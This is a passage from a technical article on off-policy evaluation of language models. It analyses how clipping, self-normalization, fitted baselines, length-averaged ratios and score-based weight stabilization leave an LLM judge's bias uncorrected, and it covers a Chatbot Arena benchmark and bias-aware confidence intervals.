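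U is the uncorrected share from the section on clipping, and 1 − U is the mean capped weight. The truncated distribution π_c gives a response its probability under the new model if that is at most c times its probability under the old model, and c times the old probability otherwise. Prompts on which the two models differ most also lose weight, because more of their responses have capped weights.

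In the running example with c = 10, the cap lowers the probability of flattering responses under the new model from 0.30 to 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. Plain responses stay at 0.70. After rescaling, flattering responses make up 0.10/0.80 = 12.5% of the truncated distribution, so the correction is −0.125 × 0.4 = −0.05. The estimate is still 0.07 too high, compared with 0.08 for clipping alone. With 1,000 labels the standard error is about 0.014, so the estimate is again several standard errors from the true value.

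The improvement is small because normalization removes only one of the two parts of the bias from clipping. Subtracting the average error under π_c from the average error under π gives

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_\pi[b]-\mathbb E_{\pi_c}[b]=\frac{1}{1-U}\,\operatorname{Cov}_\pi\!\Bigl(\Bigl(1-\frac cw\Bigr)_{+},\,b\Bigr)$$

Normalization removes the part that depends on the average error and magnifies the covariance. In the example, the covariance grows from 0.056 to 0.056/0.80 = 0.07. With 1,000-token responses and c = 10, U is 70% and normalization more than triples the covariance.

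Normalizing can make the estimate worse. In the earlier case, half of each model's responses have 100 tokens and half have 1,000. The cap removes most of the long responses' weight, so they make up only 23% of the truncated distribution. If the judge overrates only the long responses, by 0.1, normalizing reduces the remaining bias from 0.035 to 0.027. If it overrates only the short ones by the same amount, clipping alone leaves a bias of 0.0005. Normalizing then overcorrects and makes the estimate 0.027 too low, because short responses make up 77% of the truncated distribution instead of half.

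When the threshold c is very high, this method gives the plain self-normalized estimate. As c approaches zero, π_c approaches the old model's distribution, and the correction becomes the plain average of the logged residuals. Normalizing before clipping, rather than after, gives weights that average less than one, which again pulls the estimate towards the judge.

### Experiments on rankings, recommendations and text

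A study of ranked lists gives the clearest comparison of raw and normalized corrections. Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, simulated a system that fills each position of a list with one of three items. A list of 14 can therefore take almost five million forms. Each position has its own reward, and the weight for that reward covers only the items that a learned model of user behaviour judges relevant to it. They ran 10,000 simulations per condition:

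| Condition | Doubly robust estimate | Mean squared error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 8, 32,000 records | Raw weights | 0.114 | 0.0049 | 0.109 |
| Lists of 8, 32,000 records | Self-normalized | 0.105 | 0.0055 | 0.100 |
| Lists of 14, 8,000 records | Raw weights | 128.3 | 0.25 | 128.1 |
| Lists of 14, 8,000 records | Self-normalized | 6.6 | 1.02 | 5.6 |

For long lists, normalization cut the mean squared error by 95% but raised the bias from about 0.5 to 1.0. Normalization mattered more than the reward model did. Self-normalized weights with no reward model had an error of 10.6, compared with 128 for the raw doubly robust estimate. Normalization made little difference with shorter lists and more records.

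These results all come from synthetic data, and the gain comes from reducing the effect of very large weights that appear in the log. Logs of long text often contain no such weights. In those logs the raw correction has little variance to remove, and normalization helps only to the extent that the judge's error on the logged responses with the largest weights resembles its error on the new model's responses.

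The benefit also depends on the weights in other results. In synthetic tests for *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalization reduced the error in some settings with very high ratios, made no significant difference in others and sometimes slightly increased it. Kallus and Uehara found almost no effect on three classification datasets, where no weight could exceed about ten. In their hardest condition on satellite images, the error (multiplied by 1,000) was 18.0 for the ordinary doubly robust estimate and 17.8 for the self-normalized one. For sequential decisions with weak overlap, however, the guarantees for the estimate in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) require the self-normalized form.

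Landesberg and Narayan tested self-normalized weighting on real language-model responses, using only the log and no fresh responses. It picked the better of two policies only 38% of the time, less often than chance. A doubly robust estimate also uses a judge's average over fresh responses, which would protect it from the worst of these errors, but its correction term would still depend on the same few heavily weighted responses.

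### A fitted baseline instead of a division

Gupta and colleagues use the fact that weights should average one in another way. They subtract a constant β from every label before weighting and add it back afterwards, so the estimate is β plus the average of w(z − β). This is a doubly robust estimate whose judge gives every response the score β. It is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, and a formula gives the β that minimizes its variance.

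Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large samples, the estimate with this optimal baseline has a mean squared error no higher than that of self-normalized weighted labels, and usually a lower one. This is because self-normalization then behaves like a baseline equal to the policy's true value, which is generally not the best choice. On real logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, Gupta and colleagues measured an average relative error of 10.8% with the optimal baseline, 11.1% with self-normalization and 11.4% with a doubly robust estimate that used a learned reward model. Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points, so these results are weak evidence for any ranking.

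Their theorem compares estimates without a judge. An evaluator of language models already has a judge in the role of baseline, and a better one than a constant, so the question is whether a further constant still helps. Adding β to every judge score changes the ordinary doubly robust estimate to

$$\hat V_{\beta}=\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}+\beta\,(1-\bar w)$$

The added term averages zero for any fixed β. If the fresh responses are independent of the log, the proof goes through with residuals in place of labels. Self-normalization corresponds to setting β to the mean residual θ, and the best choice is

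$$\beta^{*}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(w,\,w e)}{\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)},\qquad \text{variance saved}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\pi(w,\,b)^2}{n\,\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)}$$

The dominance result therefore carries over. Kallus and Uehara in effect covered this case in 2019 with an estimate called REG, which fits both a constant and a multiplier for the reward model. They prove that in large samples REG's error is no higher than that of weighted labels, self-normalized weighted labels or the doubly robust estimate. The self-normalized doubly robust estimate corresponds to one choice of constant and multiplier, so REG is at least as good as that estimate too.

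The saving depends on the judge's error through the same covariance as the finite-sample bias, so it is zero if that error is constant or unrelated to the weights. It is largest when the judge errs most on heavily weighted responses. In the hardest conditions of Kallus and Uehara's three datasets, REG had errors of 13.6, 4.9 and 9.4, compared with 17.8, 7.3 and 10.8 for the self-normalized doubly robust estimate. Part of this gain may come from the multipliers, since REG could also adjust the multiplier on each of two reward models.

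The running example shows the method's appeal and its weakness. With the best baseline, about −0.41, the correction is exactly −0.12 in every log. This includes a log with no flattering responses, where the average weight w̄ is 0.71 and −0.41 × (1 − 0.71) = −0.12. The average weight measures how much of the new model's output is missing from the log, and the baseline supplies the judge's error on the missing part.

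But the evaluator has to estimate that baseline from the log. In the 37% of 100-label logs without a flattering response, all the weights are equal, so their estimated variance is zero and the formula for β* is undefined. In the other 63%, the estimated baseline is exactly right, but only because the example has two distinct weights and noiseless labels.

With real weights, the estimated baseline is the slope of a regression of weighted residuals on weights, and the heaviest responses largely determine that slope. Suppose one response has practically all the weight, and its residual is e₁. The slope is then e₁, and the correction is

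$$\bar w\,e_1+e_1(1-\bar w)=e_1$$

Self-normalization also gives a correction of e₁ for the same log. The optimal baseline therefore loses its advantage when the weights collapse, which is when an evaluator most needs it.

Jeunen and Gupta's proof reflects this limit. It assumes that no weight exceeds a constant W, and it shows that the average weight falls below one half with probability at most exp(−n/(2W²)). With W = 1,000, this bound drops below 5% only at about six million labels. They describe self-normalization as a stable and convenient default for very small samples, and a log of long responses with an ESS of two is a very small sample, however many labels it contains.

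Estimating the baseline from the same log also introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, like that of self-normalization. Jeunen and Gupta suggest estimating the baseline on one part of the log and applying it to the rest, which makes the estimate exactly unbiased again. But if a single heavily weighted response dominates and falls in the part that supplies the correction, the baseline is estimated without it, and the response's full weight multiplies the baseline's error.

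## Flattened weights: length-averaged ratios and weights based on the judge's score

Self-normalization keeps the weights in proportion to one another, so one or two responses can still supply most of the correction. Other fixes make the weights nearly equal, so every label counts about the same and the ESS is close to the number of labels. However, the correction reflects the new model only through the differences between the weights, and flattening removes those differences.

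### A plain average of the residuals

If every weight is exactly one, the doubly robust estimate becomes

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PP}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-g_i)$$

This is the prediction-powered estimate. It comes from prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few labels with many machine predictions, which assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples have the same source. Here one model wrote the labelled responses and another wrote the fresh ones. Xiang and colleagues derive the resulting bias in their first proposition. They give its absolute size, and with its sign it is

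$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_\pi[b]-\mathbb E_\mu[b]=\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(w,\,b)$$

The correction removes the judge's average error on the old model's responses, but it should remove the average error on the new model's responses. The second equality holds because true weights average one. It implies that the plain average is enough if the judge's error is unrelated to the weights, for example when the judge overrates every response by the same amount.

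In the running example, the plain correction is −0.004, which removes about 3% of the judge's error and leaves the estimate 0.116 too high, whereas clipping at 10 left an error of 0.08. With 1,000 noiseless labels, the plain correction has a standard error of 0.0013, so the estimate is about 90 standard errors from the truth.

A plain average can also make a correct judge-only estimate wrong. Suppose again that the judge overrates flattering responses by 0.4 and underrates plain ones by 0.17, so that its errors cancel over the new model's responses. They do not cancel over the old model's responses, because 99% of those are plain. The judge's average error there is −0.166, and subtracting it makes the estimate 0.166 too high.

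Real judges often have a larger constant error than the judge in the running example. In one test, Xiang and colleagues pooled responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, and estimated how often people would prefer them to responses from rival models.

With 1,600 labels and a judge that combined several small models, the judge-only estimate of this preference rate was off by 0.256 on average. The plain average of residuals reduced the error to 0.105. With a judge that took a majority vote, the error fell from 0.296 to 0.097. The plain average removed about 60% to 70% of the judge's error, compared with 3% in the running example.

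The plain average also did about as well as a doubly robust estimate, with the smaller error in five of eight comparisons across two benchmarks, two new policies on each and both kinds of judge. Likelihoods were unavailable, so the doubly robust estimate took its weights from a classifier trained to tell the two policies' responses apart. The result is therefore little evidence about how exact sequence weights would perform.

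PPI++, a tuned version, did worse than the plain average in seven of the eight comparisons. It multiplies the judge's scores by a factor chosen to reduce variance. As the factor approaches zero, the estimate approaches the old model's average label, which has very low variance but measures the wrong model. Tuning for low variance can therefore add bias when the policy has changed. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes comparing model responses, the error was 0.301 with PPI++ and 0.086 with the plain average.

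### The length-averaged ratio

A less obvious way to flatten the weights is to take the T-th root of each, where T is the number of tokens in the response:

$$r=w^{1/T}=\exp\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}\Bigr)$$

The length-averaged ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It comes from reinforcement learning, where the model in training differs slightly from the version that wrote the responses. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) bases a training method on it. According to the paper, without length-averaging, a few tokens can change the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths need different clipping ranges.

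A geometric mean always lies between the smallest and largest of its factors. If every token ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, so is r, however long the response. In practice r stays much closer to one, because high and low token ratios largely cancel. Under the log-normal model with a spread of s = 0.1 per token, the middle 95% of logged responses have these values:

| Tokens | Sequence weight w | Length-averaged ratio r |
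|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 to 4.3 | 0.976 to 1.015 |
| 400 | 0.0027 to 6.8 | 0.985 to 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000014 to 3.3 | 0.989 to 1.001 |
| 4,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.0005 | 0.992 to 0.998 |

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, prove the general pattern. If the log ratios of the tokens are independent and normal, the variance of w is exp(Ts²) − 1, while the variance of r shrinks in proportion to 1/T. At 1,000 tokens these variances are about 22,000 and 0.00001. A second theorem drops the normal distribution and requires only that large deviations of a token's log ratio be suitably rare:

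$$P\bigl(|\log r-\mathbb E[\log r]|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\;\le\;2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{T\varepsilon^2}{2s^2}\Bigr)$$

For 1,000 tokens, the chance that log r differs from its mean by more than 0.01 is at most 1.3%. Cai and colleagues therefore narrow their clipping range as the text gets longer. They note that methods using token ratios clip at around 0.1 from one, whereas *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* clips at around 0.0001 from one.

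In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio to train models to repair failed calls to software tools. Their limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.28. If token ratios varied as in the table, these limits would almost never apply.

These papers use the ratio for training, where a biased weight can still improve a model, but an evaluator needs the correct average. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the length-averaged ratio is no longer the exact correction for a whole response, so using it as one introduces bias.

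*ReSPO* (2026) describes the bias more exactly. Among responses of a fixed length T, weighting the log by r produces a distribution proportional to

$$\mu\cdot\Bigl(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Bigr)^{1/T}=\pi^{1/T}\,\mu^{\,1-1/T}$$

The new model's exponent is only 0.001 at 1,000 tokens, so the weighted log is still distributed almost exactly like the old model's output. The ratio can also be the same for responses with very different true weights. If the new model's log-probability is 0.01 higher per token, r is 1.01 for both a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response, although their true weights are 2.7 and about 22,000.

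If every response in the running example has 200 tokens, the weight of a flattering response falls from 30 to 1.017, and that of a plain response rises from 0.71 to 0.998. The correction shrinks from −0.12 to −0.0041, almost the same as an unweighted average would give.

The log-normal model gives a simple rule for any exponent α between zero and one. If the judge's error rises in a straight line with log w, and the weights w^α are normalized to average one, then

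$$\text{bias}=(1-\alpha)\bigl(\mathbb E_\pi[b]-\mathbb E_\mu[b]\bigr)$$

With α = 0 this is the bias of the prediction-powered estimate, and with α = 1 the bias disappears in a large log. The length-averaged ratio has α = 1/T, so at 1,000 tokens it removes a thousandth of the difference. At that length, α = 0.48 removes nearly half the difference and still gives usable weights, with an ESS of about 10%. There is therefore little reason to flatten weights with the T-th root rather than a lower one.

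### Weights based on the judge's score

Landesberg and Narayan flatten the weights differently. Their method, which they call stabilization, replaces each response's weight with a value that depends only on its judge score. The algorithm starts from self-normalized sequence weights and divides the log into folds, five by default. For each fold, it uses the other folds to fit two curves that predict the weight from the judge's score. It fits them by isotonic regression, which prevents one curve from falling as the score rises and the other from rising. Where neighbouring values break this rule, the regression replaces them with their average.

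The algorithm rescales both curves to average one and uses them to compute new weights for the responses in the held-out fold. An optional third candidate gives every response a weight of one. The algorithm then mixes the candidates, using the nonnegative shares that add up to one and minimize the estimated variance of weight times residual. Finally, it rescales the mixture to average one.

An optional guard limits the variance of the weights to one by pulling them all towards one. For weights that average one,

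$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n}=\frac{1}{1+\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)}$$

so the guard ensures an ESS of at least 50% of the sample, whatever the two models have written. Exact isotonic fitting cannot lower the ESS either, as Landesberg and Narayan prove, though their software uses a simpler rescaling without this guarantee. A high ESS after stabilization is therefore a product of the algorithm and not evidence that the old log represents the new model well.

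The mixture is chosen to minimize variance without counting bias, which also favours flat weights. Suppose every response in the running example has a true quality of 0.6. Flattering responses then score 1.0 and plain ones 0.6, so the score identifies the flattering responses perfectly, and the rising curve recovers the exact weights of 30 and 0.71. But these weights make the correction much noisier than equal weights do, so the minimum-variance mixture gives the rising curve no share. The result is the plain average, with 0.116 of the error left.

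### Responses that the judge scores alike

Even without this pull towards equal weights, a score-based weight has a limit. Averaging the true weight over all logged responses with score s gives

$$\mathbb E_\mu[w\mid g=s]=\frac{p_\pi(s)}{p_\mu(s)}$$

where p is the frequency of that score among each model's responses. The best possible score-based weights therefore make the log's judge scores match the new model's. They cannot distinguish a good response from a bad one if the judge gives both the same score.

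Now suppose the true quality of flattering responses is only 0.2, while that of plain ones is still 0.6. The judge overrates the flattering ones by 0.4, so it scores every response 0.6. The two models then have identical score distributions, so every score-based weight is one. The new model's true average is 0.48, but the corrected estimate is 0.596, again 0.116 too high. The sequence weights, 30 for flattering responses and 0.71 for plain ones, would have distinguished the two kinds.

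Calibration makes the limit stricter. Landesberg and Narayan first convert judge scores into predicted labels, using labelled responses from the old model. Their simpler version fits a rising curve to the scores, and the other also takes response length into account, since judges often favour long answers. Write f(g) for the calibrated score, and suppose that it equals the average label of logged responses with score g. For any weight m(g) that depends only on the score,

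$$\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[m(g)\,(z-f(g))\bigr]=\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[m(g)\,(\mathbb E_\mu[z\mid g]-f(g))\bigr]=0$$

The correction averages zero because calibration has already removed every error that depends on the score alone. The remaining error is the difference in quality between old-model and new-model responses with the same score, which a score-based weight cannot correct.

The theory behind stabilization avoids this problem by assuming that the judge's score contains everything relevant to the expected label. Two responses with the same score are then equally good on average, so giving them the same weight loses nothing. But under that assumption a well-calibrated judge is already unbiased for every policy, and its score needs no further correction.

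Landesberg and Narayan also bound the bias when the assumption fails. The bound is the typical size of the failure times the typical distance between the flattened and true weights. They write that stabilization shrinks this distance, but it remains large when the flattened weights are nearly equal and the true weights are very unequal. For the policy with a changed system prompt, the raw ESS of 0.6% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 in the weights, so the distance is also about 13. A typical failure of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale is then enough to push the bound above one, which makes it uninformative.

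### A residual without a label

In an ordinary doubly robust estimate, the residual is a label minus a judge score. The one that Landesberg and Narayan define and use in their experiments is the difference between two calibrated judge scores:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\hat g_\pi(x_i)+\hat w_i\bigl(\hat f_{\text{all}}(g_i)-\hat f_{-k}(g_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the calibrated score of a fresh response to the same prompt. The weighted term uses two calibration curves, one fitted to all the labels and one fitted without the fold that contains the response.

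Suppose the two curves convert a response's judge score into 0.74 and 0.73. The residual is 0.01 whether the response's label is 0.9 or 0.2, because a single label affects the residual only through its small influence on the calibration curve. The weighted term therefore measures how much calibration changes when some labels are missing, and it cannot show that the judge overrated a particular response.

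The benchmark's doubly robust estimates are calibrated judge scores plus a weighted difference between calibrations, so their accuracy shows how much noise the weights add, not how well weighted labels correct a judge.

### The benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan took their 4,961 prompts from English conversations on Chatbot Arena. The logging policy, Llama 3.3 70B, and the same four target policies as before each answered every prompt. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and these scores were the labels. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model given the same grading prompt.

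They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes, from 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the sample labeled. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds, for 16,250 runs in all. The main measure was the share of policy pairs that an estimator put in the right order, where guessing would score 50%.

Stabilization transformed the ESS:

| Target policy | ESS before | ESS after |
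|---|---|---|
| Copy of the logging policy | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% |

The tail index also rose above 10 for every policy, so very large weights had disappeared. An ESS of 95.4% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so most are fairly close to one.

The rankings did not improve to match. These are averages over all sample sizes and label fractions:

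| Estimate | Pairs in the right order | Best policy identified | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated judge on fresh responses | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge on fresh responses | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated judge, with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |
| Log only, self-normalized weights | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| Log only, stabilized weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
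| Doubly robust, weights not stabilized | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | 90.9% | 81.0% | 0.022 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, with length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |

The remaining five estimators were versions of the weighted and doubly robust estimates that used length, and two combinations of several doubly robust estimates. The combinations ordered about 92% of pairs correctly.

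With stabilized weights and no fresh responses, the typical error was almost as low as the calibrated judge's, but the estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Nearly equal weights probably explain both results. They make each policy's estimate close to the old model's average score, so all the estimates are similar. That gives a small error for policies of similar quality, and the error figures leave out the unhelpful model. The rankings include that model in four of the ten pairs, so an estimator that always placed it last and guessed the other pairs would get 70% right. The much lower result suggests that the stabilized estimates often ranked a model built to be bad above better ones.

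For the doubly robust estimate, stabilization raised the score from 78.3% to 90.9% and halved the typical error. The weighted term contained no labels of its own, so the most likely reason is that raw weights had added noise to a good judge-based estimate and flatter weights added less. The best doubly robust version still scored slightly lower than the calibrated judge alone (94.1% against 94.4%). Its confidence intervals were also less useful, at 0.140 against 0.057 for the calibrated judge on a measure that penalizes both wide intervals and missed values (lower is better).

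The calibrated judge ordered 99% of pairs correctly at one-fourteenth the cost of labelling every response, using about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them.

### Why a high ESS did not help

Landesberg and Narayan had expected stabilization to make the weighted estimates work, and they give two explanations for why it didn't. The first is that the computed likelihoods were unreliable, as the copy's raw ESS had shown. The second is that the old model rarely wrote the kind of response typical of the new ones, which limits precision even with perfect likelihoods. They argue that both problems matter, because stabilization should have improved the rankings more if bad likelihoods were the only problem, and the copy's raw ESS should have been close to 100% if poor coverage were the only one.

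The first half of that argument holds only if stabilization can repair bad likelihoods. Stabilization can smooth them, but its curves are still fitted to the raw weights. For the changed policies, those weights carried only as much information as 20 to 35 equally weighted responses. A curve fitted to so little information may reflect a few chance extremes, and the variance criterion then favours replacing it with a constant. Flattening is therefore a third possible cause, and the benchmark does not separate it from the other two.

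A different calculation could separate them. The ideal score-based weight is the frequency of a score among the new model's responses divided by its frequency in the log. An evaluator with fresh responses can estimate both frequencies by counting, without any likelihoods. Applied to calibrated scores in a large log, these weights give

$$\sum_s p_\mu(s)\,\frac{p_\pi(s)}{p_\mu(s)}\,f(s)=\sum_s p_\pi(s)\,f(s)$$

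which is the calibrated judge's average on the new model's responses. Weights obtained by counting should therefore rank the policies about as well as the calibrated judge does. If they did, the fault would lie in the likelihoods or the flattening, since the log would contain all the scores it needed. The same equation shows that even ideal score-based weights can only reproduce an estimate that the fresh responses provide directly.

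Landesberg and Narayan publish their software and the code and data for their experiments. GPT-5 labelled every response, so other researchers could repeat the benchmark with ordinary residuals (label minus judge score) and measure how much of the judge's error each kind of weight removes.

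## Measuring how far an estimate rests on the judge

After stabilization, Landesberg and Narayan's weights had an ESS above 80% even for a model they had instructed to be unhelpful. An evaluator therefore needs checks other than ESS to find out how much of the judge's error remains in an estimate. Some of these checks need only likelihoods, but the most direct one needs new labels.

### Estimating the uncorrected share

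Clipping at c leaves a fraction 1 − c/w of the judge's error on every response whose weight exceeds c, which follows from Su and colleagues' analysis of modified weights. The uncorrected share U is the average of this fraction over the new model's responses. The fresh responses are a sample of exactly those, so

$$\hat U=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl(1-\frac{c}{\tilde w_j}\Bigr)_{+}$$

The evaluator saves the new model's log-probabilities as the model writes each response, then computes the old model's log-probabilities for the same text, so the old model must still be available.

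Each term lies between zero and one, however extreme the weight. With c = 10, a weight of 30 contributes 0.67 and a weight of 30 billion contributes almost 1. The standard error is therefore at most 0.5/√N, or 0.016 for 1,000 fresh responses. A response that the old model could never have written has an infinite weight and counts as 1, so the estimate also includes responses for which overlap fails. In the running example, the estimate is 0.20, give or take 0.01.

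One minus the average clipped weight in the log has the same expected value, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses it to estimate the missing probability. But clipped weights range from zero to c, and a few responses with large weights largely determine their average. Under the log-normal model, with 1,000-token responses and c = 100, the true share is 43%. An estimate from 1,000 logged responses has a standard error of 15 percentage points, about ten times that of an estimate from 1,000 fresh ones.

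Scoring errors distort the estimated share even more. If the running example had errors as large as those inferred from the copied model, the average clipped weight would rise to about 1.4, giving an impossible share of −40%. With the same errors, the share estimated from the fresh responses would be 17%, not far from the true 20%.

The uncorrected share is an average over many logs, so it can be misleading for an unlucky log. At c = 30 it is zero in the running example, although 37% of logs with 100 labels contain no flattering response and supply no correction. One precaution is to lower any cap that exceeds the largest logged weight to that weight. This leaves the estimate unchanged, but in a log without flattering responses it lowers the cap from 30 to 0.71 and raises the share from zero to 29%.

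*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* sets its threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the log, although it notes that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data. With 1,000 responses of 4,000 tokens each, the fifth-largest weight would typically be about 0.03, and the uncorrected share would be nearly 100%.

### Widening the confidence interval

If the judge is never wrong by more than B, the bias from clipping is at most U × B. On a 0-to-1 scale an evaluator could play safe with B = 1, but the judge's scores give a tighter range. A response that the judge scores at g cannot be overrated by more than g or underrated by more than 1 − g. Writing κ for the uncorrected fraction (1 − c/w)₊ of each fresh response,

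$$-\frac1N\sum_j\kappa_j\,(1-g_j)\;\le\;\text{bias}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_j\kappa_j\,g_j$$

apart from sampling error. Suppose again that every response in the running example has a true quality of 0.6, so the judge gives flattering ones 1.0. With c = 10 the estimate is 0.68 and the bias lies between 0 and 0.20, which puts the true value between 0.48 and 0.68.

The clipped labels give the same range without the judge. Their estimate is 0.48, and the missing 20% of probability could add between 0 and 0.20, so the range is 0.48 to 0.68. The two ranges always agree in expectation, because the doubly robust estimate equals the clipped-label estimate plus the judge's score for the missing part. The judge can still reduce sampling noise, but it narrows the worst-case range only if the evaluator assumes some limit on the judge's errors.

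An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and ignores bias. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, describes the usual repair in economics, which is to add the bias bound:

$$\hat V\;\pm\;\bigl(U B+1.96\,\mathrm{SE}\bigr)$$

This is slightly wider than necessary, because the bias can push the estimate in only one direction at a time. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) gives the exact version. It replaces the whole half-width by k × SE, where k solves

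$$\Phi(k-r)-\Phi(-k-r)=0.95,\qquad r=\frac{UB}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

With 1,000 noiseless labels, many fresh responses and B = 0.4, the running example gives:

| Cap c | Uncorrected share | Bias | Standard error | Ordinary half-width | Widened half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0 | 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
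| 5 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.118 |

A lower cap makes the weights more alike. The ordinary standard error measures only the variation that remains, so the interval based on it shrinks while the bias grows. At a cap of 20, the interval contains the true value about two-thirds of the time, and at 10 almost never. *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) proves that an interval of fixed width contains the true value less often as the bias increases, and here the width also falls. In the extreme case, where the estimate uses only the judge, Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals around the average raw judge score contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

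The bias bound B has to come from evidence other than the labels already in the estimate, such as earlier audits of the same judge on other models. According to *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026), the guarantee holds if the evaluator chooses the weights without looking at the outcomes, but not if the same outcomes supply B or guide the choice through cross-validation. Reusing the labels would be dangerous in the running example, where the judge's average error in the log is 0.004 and using that as B would widen the interval by less than 0.001.

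Wider intervals make real differences harder to detect. Freeman shows that a test which allows for bias in either direction cannot guarantee to detect a difference smaller than twice the bias bound. Freeman calls this range the dead zone and proves that no other method with the same guarantee avoids it. With c = 10 the bound is 0.08, so the test may miss a difference of up to 0.16 between the new model and the old one, in either direction. Collecting more labels does not shrink this range while the cap stays fixed.

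An evaluator who cannot settle on a value of B can instead report the largest bias at which the conclusion would still be significant, as *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026) does for the combined results of several studies. For the estimate of 0.68, if the old model's quality is known to be 0.60, the widened interval first touches 0.60 at a bias of 0.059. Dividing that bias by the uncorrected share gives 0.30, so the apparent improvement is significant only if the judge overrates the uncorrected part by less than 0.30 on average. This judge overrates flattery by 0.4, so anyone who suspected an error of that size would know not to trust the improvement.

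### What the effective sample size leaves out

Once the weights have been modified, their ESS mostly reflects the modification. In the running example, a cap of 10 raised the ESS from 105 to 428, and a cap of 1 raises it to 998, even though almost all of the judge's error then remains. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum ESS of 30% of the sample, which limits variance inflation to a factor of 3.3. All four of their target policies fail this test with raw weights but pass it after stabilization.

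The evaluator can adapt the uncorrected share to weights like these by averaging (1 − ŵ/w)₊ over the fresh responses, where ŵ are any modified weights that average one. The result is the share of the new model's probability that the modified weights underrepresent, and the bias is at most this share times the range of the judge's errors. In the running example, equal weights underrepresent 29% of the probability and the errors range over 0.4, so the bound is 0.116, which equals the actual bias. For 1,000-token responses, the log-normal model gives equal weights an underrepresented share of 89%, although their ESS is 100%.

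Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026) argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that the raw ESS approximates the uncertainty of one method, self-normalized weighting, but that evaluators have come to treat it as a general measure of reliability. Two datasets with identical weights have the same ESS, but the estimate can be noisier in the one whose outcomes vary more. The ESS does not describe the error of methods that rely on a fitted model of the outcome.

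The usual formula for the variance of a weighted estimate divides the variance of the outcomes by the ESS. Huang and colleagues, who use the formula for training, note that it requires the weights and outcomes to be only weakly correlated. In a correction term, the outcomes are the judge's residuals, which may be strongly correlated with the weights because the judge often errs most on heavily weighted responses. With 1,000 labels in the running example, the logged residuals have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the ESS is 105, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.004. The actual standard error of the self-normalized correction is 0.027, nearly seven times as large.

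A low raw ESS is still a useful warning. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on responses from versions of itself up to ten updates old, the ESS collapsed shortly before accuracy did. But a high ESS is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals instead, and using simulations to check how often they contain the true value. The simulations are essential for clipped estimates, because the ordinary intervals for these estimates are narrowest where the bias is largest.

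### How often the old model wrote typical responses

Another approach is to ask whether the log contains the kind of response the new model usually writes. Take a set of responses that makes up a fraction α of the new model's output and a fraction β of the log. Landesberg and Narayan prove that a weighted estimate has a standard error of at least

$$\mathrm{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

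Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label noise within the set, and χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their probability inside it. The proof uses only the variance from label noise on these responses. A residual contains the same noise as the label, so the bound also holds for the correction term, and even a perfect judge would not lower the bound. For flattering responses in the running example, α is 0.30, β is 0.01 and χ² is zero. With σ = 0.3 and 1,000 labels, the standard error is at least 0.028.

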